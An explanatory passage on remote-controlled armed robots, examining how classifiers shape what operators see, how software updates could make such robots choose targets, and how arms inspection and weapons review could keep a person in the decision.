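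An operator supervising seven robots can't watch every video carefully, so software has to decide when to alert the operator and what to show. If a trained classifier makes that decision, it may show a suspicious truck but leave out the family standing behind it. The operator still approves every shot, but that judgment depends on a learned component that engineers can't fully verify. An army that wants the safety benefits of remote control will therefore have to limit the number of robots per operator, or at least allow only one of an operator's robots to be armed at a time.

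### After a software update

Asaro also asked how easily an army could turn a remote-controlled tank into an autonomous weapon by updating its software. For the tracked robot, that depends on the firing chain. If every command passes through one computer on the robot, as in Foster-Miller's design, new software on that computer could issue the commands itself, with no change to the cameras, motors or gun.

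A separate arming path like Kongsberg's makes this harder, but if the operator leaves the arming switch on, updated software could choose one target after another. Designers could require the operator to press again for every burst and build that rule into a circuit that ordinary updates can't change.

Even this doesn't prove that a person makes the decision. Somebody could connect a program to the control station to send the signal in place of the operator, and an inspector who examined only the robot wouldn't be able to tell. An army that wanted to reassure others would have to let them inspect the control station as well, and probably keep records of who approved each shot.

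The senior review required by the American directive covers part of the problem, but it works only if the people who install an update recognise that it adds a target-selecting mode and report it. Retraining a classifier to draw more accurate boxes around objects can look like routine maintenance, but it also brings the robot closer to choosing targets well enough that a commander might be tempted to let it.

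Sharkey describes the opposite route, in which an army develops an autonomous surveillance robot and adds a weapon later. The United States armed the Predator, originally a surveillance drone, in 2001. Sharkey worries that lawyers may not review such a robot as a weapon until the army arms it, when most of the development is finished.

Remote-controlled robots may need only new software to start choosing their own targets. An army therefore can't rely on buying them as a lasting safeguard, although the possibility of an update doesn't make them less safe today.
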